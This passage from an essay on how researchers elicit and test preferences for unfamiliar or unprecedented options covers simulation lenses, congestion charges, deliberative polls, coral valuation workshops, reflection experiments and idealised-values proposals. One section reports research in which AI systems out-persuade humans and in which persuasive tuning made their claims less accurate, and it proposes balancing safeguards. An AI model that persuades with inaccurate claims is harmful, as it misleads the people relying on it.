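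The order in which participants wore the lenses also affected their answers. Participants who began with the mildest pair gave lower values overall than most of the others. Those who began with the strongest gave values about 0.2 higher than people who wore the three in order from mild to severe, a gap as large as the difference between the two worst levels of sight. The researchers adjusted the averages for order, but Sobel's problem of sequence still affects each person's own answer.

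The volunteers were unusual. Letters to 2,000 addresses produced 77 replies and 42 participants, and the other 66 participants came by word of mouth. The drug company Novartis paid for the study and had a commercial interest in the result, because a treatment that prevents blindness looks like better value when people consider blindness worse.

The most serious criticism is that the lenses simulated the wrong kind of vision loss. Butt, Crossland and colleagues point out in *Simulation contact lenses for AMD health state utility values in NICE appraisals* (2014) that light from every part of a scene reaches every part of the front of the eye. A black spot on a contact lens therefore blocks some of the light from everything, making the whole picture darker and more blurred. The disease damages the retina at the back of the eye, which leaves the patient with a blind spot in the middle of the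 picture.

Butt and colleagues tested lenses of a similar design on five people with healthy eyes, three of them co-authors. Everyone saw less sharply, but nobody had a blind spot. Since a blind spot makes it much harder to read or recognise a face, they concluded that the lenses had made the disease seem less severe than it is.

The experiment may therefore have had two opposing faults. The lenses did not reproduce the blind spot, which would make the participants' values too high, or adaptation, which would make them too low compared with patients' own. If these errors had cancelled out, the participants would have agreed with the patients and the simulation would have looked accurate. So agreement between a simulation and later experience is weaker evidence when nobody has checked what the simulation reproduces.

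These values affected decisions about treatment. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the National Health Service in England on whether treatments are worth their cost, used them to appraise ranibizumab, a drug for eye diseases. In one appraisal, an extra year in full health cost between £16,585 and £39,712 using the values from the lenses, and between £21,504 and £50,879 using another researcher's values from patients. The institute's usual limit is between £20,000 and £30,000.

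### Congestion charges people had tried

Some cities have tried out an entire policy on their residents, which avoids the chauffeur experiment's problem of leaving out other people. From January to July 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to cross into or out of the city centre on weekdays. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Just over a third of residents had supported the charge shortly before the trial, but in a referendum that September about 53% of the city's voters wanted to keep it. The government brought it back permanently in 2007, and support kept rising.

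Gothenburg introduced a charge in January 2013 without a trial. Support there rose too, from about a third of residents to roughly half. About 57% still voted against the charge in a 2014 referendum, but the city kept it.

The change could mean that experience corrected people's expectations. Drivers may have feared paying a great deal for no benefit, then found that the queues were shorter. But it could also reflect status quo bias, which De Brigard suspected in answers about the experience machine. A person who disliked change would oppose the charge before it was introduced, then have a reason to oppose its removal once it was in place.

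Maria Börjesson, Jonas Eliasson and Carl Hamilton tried to separate these explanations in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (2016). They used surveys of Gothenburg residents from before and after the charge began. The surveys covered residents' support for the charge, their own interests, such as how much they would have to pay, and their attitudes to related issues, such as the environment and taxation. This let the researchers test whether changes in those interests and attitudes accounted for the rise in support.

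An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that before the charge half of residents believe it will reduce queues. Support is 50% among these believers and 10% among the doubters, so 30% of the city is in favour. A year later support has risen to 42%. There are two simple ways this could have happened:

- The share of believers has risen to 80%, while support within each group has stayed the same (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%). People have changed their minds about what the charge does.
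- The share of believers is still half, but support has risen to 62% among believers and 22% among doubters (0.5 × 62% + 0.5 × 22% = 42%). People with the same beliefs as before have become more favourable.

Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton found a pattern more like the second and concluded that status quo bias was the main reason for the change. Gothenburg is a good place to look for this bias because it had much less congestion than Stockholm to begin with, so drivers had less benefit to discover.

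The test identifies status quo bias mainly by ruling out other explanations, so anything the surveys missed could be mistaken for it. For example, a driver might learn that the bills arrive automatically and are easy to pay. If no question covered this knowledge, its effect on support would look like bias. Status quo bias could also be mistaken for a response to new beliefs, because someone who has come to accept the charge may then start to believe that it has shortened the queues.

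Researchers could better tell whether people learned from a trial or just got used to it by asking them again after it has ended. Residents who learned something true about the traffic should keep supporting the charge for as long as they remember it, but if they had only become used to paying, their support should fade as they get used to not paying. Stockholm's vote came close to this test, because the charge had been off for about seven weeks and a majority still wanted it back. But seven weeks may be too short for the old arrangement to feel normal again, and the vote followed a long public campaign, so the result is only modest evidence that residents had learned something.

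## Does group discussion produce lasting answers?

Stockholm's residents heard months of argument before their referendum, much of it from campaigners. Researchers who use group discussion to help people form preferences try to hold fairer discussions. The best-known method is deliberative polling, which the American political scientist James Fishkin developed.

A deliberative poll begins like an ordinary one, with a random sample of the public filling in a questionnaire. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps. Participants receive a briefing, checked by experts with opposing views, that gives the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. They then discuss the proposals in small moderated groups, and each group agrees on questions for a panel of competing experts. At the end, everyone answers the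 original questions again in private. Nobody asks the group for a verdict, so participants have less reason to go along with the majority. Where possible, a control group fills in both questionnaires without the briefing or discussion.

### Kites, wind farms and coral

Environmental economists have used a smaller version, the market stall, to value things most people know little about. Participants meet in small groups to question the researchers and talk among themselves. They then spend about a week at home thinking and consulting their families before returning to state their willingness to pay. *Contingent Valuation: Environmental Polling or Preference Engine?* (MacMillan, Hanley and Lienhoop, 2006) asks whether such surveys record preferences people already have or help people form them.

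MacMillan and his colleagues compared an unfamiliar good, the reintroduction of a bird of prey called the red kite, with a familiar one, electricity from wind power. After several rounds of valuation, the average value of the red kite project differed significantly from its initial value, while the average for wind power did not. Information, time to think and discussion all influenced the kite values. The researchers concluded that a single survey question may be enough for familiar goods but not for a rare species.

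That fits the idea that people construct preferences for unfamiliar things, although a bird and a power source differ in more than familiarity. The result also shows only that the first answers about kites were not final, not that the later ones were better. Lienhoop and MacMillan offer some evidence that the later answers may be better, from a wilderness study comparing the market stall with personal interviews. Interviewees had little motivation and felt short of time. Market-stall participants were more engaged, more of them gave an answer, and their social and economic circumstances explained their values better. But the students who priced unpleasant noises also gave orderly answers, even though those answers were anchored to an arbitrary number.

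In *Willingness to pay for unfamiliar public goods*, the Norwegian researchers Aanesen, Armstrong and colleagues (2015) took the approach further with cold-water coral, which lives too deep for most people ever to see. The reefs grow by less than 25 millimetres a year, so a reef that a trawler destroys in an afternoon would take centuries to replace. The government was considering whether to extend the protected area from 2,445 square kilometres to 5,000 or 10,000. The researchers invited people to workshops, explained the coral and then gave them a choice experiment. On average, participants were willing to pay between €274 and €287 for more protection, and they cared most about whether the coral served as a habitat for fish.

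The workshop itself seems to have raised these values. Sandorf, Aanesen and Navrud (2016), in *Valuing unfamiliar and complex environmental goods*, showed an internet panel the same visual information in a video, and the panel's values were significantly lower. Many internet respondents chose to keep things as they were, especially those who rushed through the survey or thought it would have no consequences. Workshop participants may have paid more attention, or they may have felt awkward offering nothing after a scientist had told them in person about fragile reefs. A useful comparison would be a third group who watched the video alone in a quiet room, with nothing to do but finish the survey.

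The workshops produced different answers in different countries. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Ireland, a much smaller share of participants said they would pay, according to Hakai Magazine's *Valuing the Unknown*. Irish participants were also more willing to accept environmental damage as a cost of economic growth. Margrethe Aanesen attributes the difference partly to culture and partly to the financial crisis, which had hit Ireland much harder. *Willingness to pay to protect cold water corals* (Armstrong, Aanesen and colleagues, 2019) still found support for protection in both countries, in workshops and online.

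### The effect of a quiz score

One experiment in the coral study shows that a small part of the procedure can change people's values. In *Effects of Experience, Knowledge and Signals on Willingness to Pay*, LaRiviere, Czajkowski and colleagues (2014) gave participants an eight-question quiz after the introduction, which included questions such as whether a coral is an animal, a plant or a fungus. They told a random half how many answers they had got right. Everyone then made 12 choices between levels of protection. The analysis covers 397 people.

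Participants who got seven or eight answers right chose more consistently than the others, with a k about 55% larger in the random utility model. They would also pay 3,121 kroner ($530) a year for the best plan, while the others would pay 1,109 kroner. Neither difference is proof that knowledge had an effect, because people who already cared about the sea may have listened more closely.

The random part of the experiment is more informative. Telling people their scores had no significant effect on those who had done badly, but it changed the values of those who had done well:

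| High scorers' willingness to pay, in kroner a year | Not told their score | Told their score |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve of 5,000 km² | −854 | 508 |
| Reserve of 10,000 km², as reported | −263 | 776 |
| Reserve of 10,000 km², recalculated | −34 | 907 |

The last row is a correction calculated from the working paper's weights on size and cost. The working paper's figures for the larger reserve match those weights only if a number for the smaller reserve is used, which looks like a mistake. After the correction, knowing the score added about 1,360 kroner ($227) to the value of the smaller reserve and 940 kroner ($157) to that of the larger. The working paper's abstract gives the increase as $150 to $200. The abstract of the published version, *The value of familiarity* (LaRiviere, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2014), gives it as $85 to $129, but in the working paper those are the values held by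 people who knew their scores, not the increases.

All these figures are imprecise. The −854 has a standard error of 451, and the model treats each person's 12 choices as independent, which tends to make estimates look more certain than they are. Still, reduced error cannot explain a value that changes from negative to positive. The researchers also looked for an effect on consistency. Among high scorers, k was about 15% larger for those who knew their score, but this difference could easily be chance.

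Learning that they had got seven questions right taught people nothing about coral, so by the definition used here, the score steered them. LaRiviere and colleagues suggest a more flattering explanation, in which cautious people hold back money when they doubt their understanding and spend it once they know that they have understood. They also suggest that people who hear that they are well informed may start to feel like connoisseurs, or feel a duty to protect the reefs. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Deliberative events give participants many such signals, from a moderator's praise to being chosen to take part, and organisers seldom vary them at random.

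### Talking about ill health

Discussion matters less, on average, when people value states of health. For *The effect of reflection and deliberation on health state values* (2019), Karimi, Brazier and Paisley held 13 meetings in Sheffield, England, each with two to seven people and lasting about two hours. Participants first valued six states of health by time trade-off, the method used with the contact lenses. They then used a booklet to score how each state would affect six parts of life, such as dignity, relationships and being a burden to others. After discussing their scores, they valued the states again without seeing their first answers.

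For a typical health state, 75% of the 57 people who completed the tasks gave a different value the second time, and most of the changes were at least 0.1 on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. But the rises and falls nearly cancelled out, so no average moved by more than 0.06. People's values didn't converge either, as the spread grew for four of the six states and shrank for two.

The recordings help explain this. Of the 33 disagreements the researchers counted, only five ended in agreement. Participants agreed to differ in 19 and ignored the other nine. They sometimes attributed a disagreement to personality, family support or past experience of illness. Participants rarely learned anything new. One exception was a person who had assumed that doctors can always control pain and was dismayed to hear that they can't.

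The study had no control group, so discussion may not have caused these offsetting changes. People who value the same state twice in two hours may well give different numbers without any discussion. An older experiment suggests that much of the change would have happened anyway. In *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, Stein, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2006) had 15 people value 41 states over five meetings. After each discussion, members could revise the answers in front of them, and they changed only 16 out of 441. The two studies used different valuation methods, but the difference between 75% and under 4% is probably due in large part to whether people could see their earlier answers.

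Stein's group still thought the discussions were valuable. Some said that knowing they would have to justify an answer made them think harder about it. If so, the prospect of discussion had already improved the first answers, and comparing values before and after the discussions would miss that benefit.

Discussion can move averages when the question is about other people. In *Does the Process of Deliberation Change Individuals’ Health State Valuations?*, Robinson and Bryan used the person trade-off, which asks how many patients with one condition doctors would have to treat to do as much good as treating a given number with another. After deliberation, 74% of participants changed their answers, and the group's average values changed too. This method raises questions of fairness between patients, which are easier to argue about than whether you would find it unbearable to need help with dressing.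 A choice about permanent life in a simulated world involves both kinds of question, so a discussion might change what people think about leaving their families behind while hardly affecting how they imagine the life itself.

### A weekend in Dallas and the year after

None of these studies asked people again months later. The best evidence on durability comes from America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed 523 registered voters who took part and 844 others in a control group, all from the same nationally representative panel. The participants spent a long weekend discussing 47 proposals about immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.

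The researchers focused on 26 proposals that sharply divided Republicans and Democrats. On 20 of them, the parties' average positions moved closer together. Some changes were as large as 40 percentage points, for example among Republicans on the harshest immigration proposals. Extreme answers often become more moderate when people repeat a survey, but that can't explain these changes, because the control group's extreme answers hardly moved.

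To measure how much of the change lasted, the researchers combined answers to the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table shows how far the participants' average score had moved from its starting point.

| Issue | At the end of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | −1.17 | −0.34 |
| Foreign policy | −1.00 | −0.16 |
| Economy | +0.53 | +0.07 |
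| Health care | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Environment | −0.13 | +0.07 |
| All 26 proposals | −0.27 | −0.09 |

By July 2020, about 29% of the shift in views on immigration remained, along with about 15% of the shift on foreign policy and the economy. Health care looks like an exception, but the pandemic that had begun in the meantime could have changed anyone's views on it. After the researchers adjusted for changes in the control group, the overall long-term effect on policy views appeared to "wash out".

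The weekend's effect on behaviour lasted longer. A year later, participants' voting intentions and votes differed significantly from the control group's. Fishkin and colleagues think the event made people more politically engaged, which affected their votes even though most of their policy views had drifted back. This result is encouraging for people who want better citizens, but less useful to a researcher who wants to know what people prefer, because engagement is not a preference for any of the options.

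The organisers reply that fading doesn't undermine the poll's main purpose, which is to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh in their minds. In their view, participants later forget the arguments and return to their usual friends and news, so their opinion in July is simply less informed. That defence is reasonable if participants learned something and then forgot it, but opinions would also fade if they came from the mood of a friendly weekend. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by sending a random half of the participants a summary of the arguments before the later survey. The summary should bring back much of the change if people had forgotten their reasons, but little of it if the mood had caused the change.

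The defence also works better for advice than for permanent choices. A government can use a recommendation the day after a weekend of discussion, but someone who agreed that weekend to settle on Mars would have to live with the choice long after the discussion's effect on their views had faded.

### Mixed groups and like-minded ones

Since the 1960s psychologists have found that discussion often pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned, an effect called group polarization. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people in Colorado, in groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberal groups generally became more liberal and the conservative ones more conservative, even in the answers people gave privately afterwards.

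Groups may polarize because a group that leans one way produces more arguments for that side, which gives its members new reasons for what they already believed. Members may also want to be at least as committed as the other members. The organisers of deliberative polls try to prevent both effects by assigning people to groups at random, providing a briefing with arguments the group might not have thought of, and keeping the questionnaires private. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and others later examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls and found no routine or strong polarization. Some of them had helped to create the method, but the sample is large enough that they are unlikely to have missed a large effect.

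Random mixing works well on issues that divide the public about equally. It may work less well for an unprecedented option, because most people can lean the same way. In Weijers's survey, 84% of students refused Nozick's experience machine. A group of 13, the average size in Dallas, from such a population would contain about 11 people who refuse and two who accept, and roughly one group in ten would have nobody who accepts. Members would mostly hear reasons for refusing. To test whether the balance of opinion in a group affects its final answers, organisers could put equal numbers from each side in every group and compare the results with those of ordinary mixed groups.

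### Who writes the briefing

Critics also distrust the briefing materials, because whoever chooses the arguments may influence the outcome. Fishkin and colleagues reply that experts on opposing sides check the text, and that participants can question other experts afterwards. They add that when organisers have tested the parts of a deliberative poll separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Fishkin and colleagues also worry that information alone can make partisans more stubborn, though later experiments by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter rarely found this effect.

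Although information alone had a weak effect, the briefing could still bias the results because it sets the agenda for the discussion. A biased text could have little effect on someone reading alone but a large effect on a group that spends 90 minutes talking about it. In the red kite study, information alone also had an effect. Most Americans have heard the arguments about immigration before, while a briefing on an unfamiliar bird may be all a participant knows about it.

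Opposing experts are good at spotting each other's exaggerations, but they won't object to an assumption they share. Two specialists on space settlement might disagree about the cost and the danger, yet both assume that the settlers would get along. If researchers had two separate teams each write a balanced briefing, and gave each briefing to half the groups, the results would show how much the writers' choices affect the groups' answers.

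### Deliberating about AI products

Recent deliberative polls on artificial intelligence come closer to unprecedented options, since some of their questions concern technology that does not exist yet. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers, and were compared with control groups. Such algorithms are already in use, so the question was mainly how to regulate existing technology.

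A month later, 503 people in India and the United States took part in a forum on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists Microsoft, PayPal, DoorDash, Oracle and Cohere as partners alongside Meta. The forum's guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Companies designing products need answers to both, but neither covers whether people want agents at all.

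Also in November 2025, Meta and the Stanford lab held a forum on AI wearables, such as glasses with a built-in assistant. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), participants considered the trade-offs of sharing their data. The questions covered present uses, wearables ten years from now, and the use of AI glasses in public in a hypothetical future. The lab compared participants with a control group. Because Meta sells such glasses, outsiders have good reason to want to see the briefing.

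Researchers could follow up on the ten-year questions in 2035, when many participants will probably have worn the glasses or lived among people who do. Asking both groups again would show whose earlier answers came closer to their later ones, and so test whether deliberation helps people predict what they will want. The comparison would be fair only if the glasses of 2035 resemble the ones people discussed, and even then living with them might have changed what people want.

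### An AI system as the discussion partner

Groups are expensive to assemble, and some researchers want to automate part of the work. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues ask in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* whether automated deliberation could make far more people into deliberative voters. An automated moderator can share out speaking time and leave the arguing to the human participants. An AI system that discusses the option directly with each person has a much bigger role. MacMillan and his colleagues wanted people to have information "sufficient to their needs", and such a system can answer whatever question someone has, which a film or printed briefing cannot.

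Such a system may also be very good at changing minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Persuasion by AI can also last. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had Americans talk with an AI system about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later, whereas most of the change in Dallas had gone after ten months.

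Lasting persuasion is welcome when the arguments are true, as the great majority were in that experiment. But in Hackenburg's earlier research, published in 2025, AI systems discussed politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, and the training and instructions that made the systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Researchers can check claims about conspiracy theories or politics afterwards, but nobody can check much of what a system tells someone about daily life in a world that doesn't exist yet.

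A researcher who uses an AI system to familiarize people with an unprecedented option should not rely on instructing it to be neutral. One safeguard is to have each participant talk to two systems, one arguing for the option and one against, and to vary which comes first. Using a human for one side would be unbalanced if the AI system can out-argue champion debaters. If people's final answers depend on which system they met first, the conversations have not given them a settled preference. The researcher should also repeat the experiment with systems from different developers, since two systems built on the same model may leave out the same things.

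## Does longer reflection settle an answer?

People can also think about an option alone, where no partner can out-argue them. Economists have given people a night to think about a question before answering, and psychologists have asked people to pause for a minute or write down their reasons. Some philosophers and AI researchers have proposed reflection lasting thousands of years, which nobody can test.

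### Sleeping on a price

In 1992 Dale Whittington and colleagues published an experiment on water supply in Anambra State, Nigeria. Interviewers described public taps and private connections, then took half the respondents' answers on the spot and came back the next day for the rest. People who had a night to think said they would pay about 37% less for public taps and 32% less for private connections.

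Whittington and others later ran similar experiments in India, Bangladesh, Mozambique and Vietnam, with about 2,500 respondents in all. Cook, Jeuland and colleagues (2011) combine the results in *Giving stated preference respondents “time to think”*. The surveys covered improved cholera and typhoid vaccines that people in those countries generally could not yet buy. On average, people with a night to think would pay 41% less for a vaccine for themselves, and 28% less for vaccines for the household, than people without. The 41% average includes a 105% fall in Vietnam, where the model gave one cholera vaccine a negative value. Without that result, the average fall is 36%. Several of the differences were not statistically significant, but nearly all were in the same direction.

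In Mozambique, households with a night to think wanted 1.1 fewer vaccines at the lowest price and 0.6 fewer at the average price. Lower choice error alone would not explain this, because if the night had only made people more careful, more of them should have bought the vaccine when it was cheap and fewer when it was expensive. The households either wanted the vaccines less or had remembered what else they needed to buy.

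Some people did become more consistent. In Vietnam, where everyone made six choices, the researchers looked for contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Of the 200 people who answered immediately, 22 contradicted themselves, compared with 14 of the 200 who had a night to think. Cook and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.05, but an ordinary one-sided comparison of the two proportions gives about 0.08, so this is weak evidence. The people who answered immediately could then revise their choices overnight, and their revised answers contained fewer contradictions. In *Giving respondents "time to think" reduces response randomness in repeated discrete choice tasks*, Börger and Cook (2016) also report reduced error in a later survey about coastal and marine resources.

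A night to think can also remove the influence of an arbitrary starting price. In a 1999 study of sanitation in the Philippines, described by Cook and colleagues, people who answered immediately were willing to pay more if the interviewer began with a higher price. The starting price made no difference among people who had time to think. In Ariely's experiments, by contrast, the starting figure still affected people's prices after nine rounds of listening to an unpleasant noise. Few people have anything to compare the price of such a noise with, whereas a household can compare a sewer charge with its other bills.

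It is less clear that thinking changed the answers. People given the extra night reported spending a median of 20 minutes on the question, and those who spent longer did not give significantly different answers. The interviewer's absence may have mattered more, since people find it easier to refuse a product when they haven't just heard someone describe it for half an hour. Many also talked to their families (69% consulted their spouse), but demand fell just as clearly among people who discussed the vaccine with nobody.

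Nobody in these experiments could buy the vaccine, so the results cannot show which answers were closer to what people would really have paid. People usually say they would pay more than they really do, as they did for the Amazon rainforest, and that is a reason to trust the lower figures. But a procedure that lowered every answer by 40% would look equally good by that standard, even if people learned nothing from it.

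### Remembering that people adapt

Longer reflection does not help people who spend it thinking about the wrong things. Healthy people generally underestimate how well people with disabilities and serious illnesses say they feel. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues say in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005) that this is partly because healthy people don't foresee how much patients will adapt.

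Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein (2005), in *Disability and Sunshine*, tested two kinds of exercise that might correct such forecasts. One addressed narrow focus, the tendency to think only about what a disability would change and forget the meals, friends and television programmes that would stay the same. The other addressed adaptation by having people recall how feelings about bad events change with time. The adaptation exercise raised people's expectations of life with a disability, but the exercise against narrow focus did not.

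Broadening people's focus does work for some predictions. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe research in which football fans predicted how a win or a defeat would affect their happiness. Fans who first thought carefully about the other events that would demand their attention made more moderate predictions. A match is over in an afternoon and other events soon draw attention away from it, whereas a disability affects many of those other events too, so thinking about an ordinary day may remind people of more difficulties.

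Ubel and his colleagues could choose a suitable exercise because earlier research had shown which mistake people were making. But for an unprecedented option, nobody knows whether people will adapt. An exercise that led would-be settlers to expect to get used to Mars would correct their forecasts if settlers do adapt, but mislead them if they don't.

### Reasons that come too easily

People often begin reflecting on a choice by asking why they prefer one option. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that this can make choices worse, at least by experts' standards. In their first study, 49 students rated strawberry jams. Those who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than those who only rated them.

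In the second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Evaluating every attribute resembles part of the method that Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic recommended for public decisions, although in their method an analyst then combines the judgements.

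Disagreeing with the experts about jam is not necessarily a mistake, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, asked people later whether they were happy with what they had chosen. Forty-three women studying at the University of Virginia each looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous pictures. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. The experimenter then told each student that she could take a poster home, and left the room while she chose.

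Of the students who had not analysed the posters, 95% took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 64% of those who had. An average of 25 days later, another experimenter reached 40 of the students by telephone. She asked, among other things, whether they had hung the poster up and how much they would want for it. The students who had analysed the posters were less satisfied (p = 0.02).

Wilson and colleagues think people struggle to explain why a Monet appeals to them but can easily say that its subject is dull. In their view, people then adopt the opinion their reasons support, choose accordingly, and return to their usual taste over the next few weeks. Surveying the students on the day they chose would not have revealed the problem, because those who gave reasons rated their chosen posters about as highly as the other students did.

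But regret over choosing a picture of a cat can't explain the result for the 14 students who gave reasons and still took the Monet or the Van Gogh. Their average satisfaction score was −0.10, compared with 0.23 for the students who took the same kind of poster without giving reasons. (A score of 0 is average.) Giving reasons may have made them more critical of whatever they took home, although with so few people the difference could also be chance.

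Knowledge seems to protect people's attitudes from shifting when they analyse their reasons. In a 1989 study that Wilson and colleagues cite, this analysis changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not those of knowledgeable people. Nobody has first-hand knowledge of an unprecedented option. Its price and dangers are easy to put into words, so they may dominate the decision even if they would matter less in daily life than something nobody can yet describe.

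### Philosophers who stop to think

Philosophers have more practice at reflection than most people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, compared how 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects responded to trolley problems, in which someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar by causing another person's death. In one version, the person diverts the boxcar with a switch, and in another, they push a hiker into its path.

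Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question. They were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond if the case were described differently. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley problem, compared with 49 for the other participants.

On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated using the switch 3.2 on average if they saw that case first. The average was 4.2 if they had already considered pushing someone or dropping someone through a trapdoor. This order effect was about as large among philosophers as among the others, and no smaller among people who had to reflect. Reflection did change people's answers in another way, so they were thinking about the cases. Only 39% of those who reflected gave both of their trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54% of those who answered in their own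 time.

Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between certainly saving some of the people threatened by a disaster and taking a gamble that might save everyone or nobody. Among the philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options gave the number who would die, but only 32% did when the same options gave the number who would be saved. Again, asking people to reflect did not measurably reduce the difference. Philosophers who reported holding a stable opinion on such questions before the experiment were no less suggestible than the rest. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed these findings.

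Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, gave philosophical cases to just over 1,800 members of the public. In one case, Wanda reads the correct time from a clock that stopped days ago. Philosophers mostly say that she doesn't know the time, but many other people say she does. The researchers tried four ways of making people reflect:

- a delay of 40 or 60 seconds
- double pay for the "right" answer
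- a warning that they would have to explain their answer
- a mathematical puzzle to get them thinking analytically

Kneer and colleagues report only two signs of change in 18 comparisons with people who simply answered, and both were shifts further from the philosophers' view. One of these could easily be chance (p = 0.15). People who took longer without being asked to also gave much the same answers as faster ones. The experiments were large enough to detect moderate effects but could have missed small ones. Byrd, in *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy*, reviews a wider range of studies and finds reliable links between reflection and philosophical judgement, though he thinks the role of reflection may depend on other factors.

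Kneer and colleagues suggest that people change an answer when they can see that it was wrong by their own standards, and otherwise use the time to find reasons for keeping it. This also fits the vaccine surveys. Someone who forgot about the rent will recognise the mistake overnight, but nothing in an ordinary evening would show a person that their opinion about the switch was wrong. Similarly, a few days' thought might correct a would-be emigrant's sums without changing how they imagine life on Mars.

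### From minutes to years

Defenders of reflection can reply that a minute's delay is weak evidence of what people would conclude after ten years of reading widely, arguing with opponents and perhaps changing their minds more than once. Kneer and colleagues accept that they have not tested richer kinds of reflection, such as a long conversation with a questioner who varies the examples and draws out their implications.

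The ethics professors in the trolley experiment provide some evidence about longer periods of reflection. Many of them must have encountered these cases years earlier, yet 26% gave both cases the same rating when the switch case came first and 56% did when it came second. Their years of study had evidently not removed this order effect, which was at least as large among them as among other philosophers. However, they were answering an online questionnaire, and a philosopher's rating can vary from day to day while the view she defends in print stays the same. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they still wouldn't expect the order to much sway Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic articles on trolley problems.

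Years of study haven't made philosophers agree, either. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 46 years after Nozick introduced the experience machine, about 77% of philosophers said they would refuse to enter it and 13% said they would enter. This disagreement is a reason to doubt that longer reflection will settle the question.

### Reflection beyond a lifetime

Longer reflection may fail to settle an answer because people think too slowly, know too little or don't live long enough. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In the simplest case, a person who wants a diamond asks for box A, but would ask for box B if they knew the diamond was there.

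Most cases are harder, and Yudkowsky named three difficulties. "Spread" is uncertainty about where a person's thinking would end up. "Muddle" is conflict within a person or between people. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as they are now. He wanted the system to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and to require much stronger agreement to impose a change than to prevent something people would regret.

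Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, described a more explicit procedure in *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012). It starts with a precise model of one person's brain in a simulated environment. The simulated person has as much time and computing power as they want, and can consult copies of themselves or create a society of advisers. Whatever goal they finally write down becomes the goal of an AI system. The system could estimate this goal without anyone running the simulation, much as a mathematician can prove things about a number too large to write out. But the simulated person might go mad or drift towards values that the original person would detest, so they would have to spend some of their time guarding against both.

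The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill want living people to do the reflecting. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent catastrophes, then take time to consider what kind of future would be best. MacAskill suggested in a 2018 interview that this period, called the long reflection, might last tens of thousands of years. Ord thinks people would need enough confidence in the general direction before each step they could not reverse, but would not have to answer every question before doing anything.

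The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that stopping anyone from taking such steps would require a very powerful world government, which might be hard to remove afterwards. Such a government could also influence the conclusion, since it would have to decide which ways of life people could try in the meantime.

In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the idea behind these proposals, that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. Somebody has to choose the idealisation. You might become a different person after a thousand years in a library than after a thousand years of travel. You would need to rely on your present values to decide which version to trust, but the procedure was supposed to improve those values. Carlsmith also thinks that waiting for an imaginary self to tell you what matters is too passive.

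He accepts that people make ordinary mistakes, such as asking for the wrong box. Beyond those, he thinks an imagined adviser has only as much authority as people decide to give it. Idealised values could play the larger role some philosophers want for them only if strong factual assumptions hold, for example that most reasonable ways of reflecting would lead a person to the same conclusions.

### Two arguments in two orders

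A simple model shows how that assumption can fail. A person's view of an option is a number between −1 (completely against) and +1 (completely in favour). There are two arguments, one at +1 and one at −1. The person starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each argument on hearing it.

| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|
| For, then against | +0.5 | −0.25 |
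| Against, then for | −0.5 | +0.25 |

The person hears the same arguments either way but reaches opposite conclusions. If they hear nothing more, they will give the same answer for the rest of their life, so both conclusions would pass a test of stability.

More time won't settle a person's view if they keep hearing the two arguments in turn. Their view will eventually alternate between +⅓ and −⅓, depending on which argument they heard last.

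The order stops mattering if every argument counts equally. For the nth argument, the rule would be

new view = old view + (argument − old view) ÷ (n + 1).

The first argument moves the person halfway, and the second moves them a third of the way. Whichever comes first, they end at 0.

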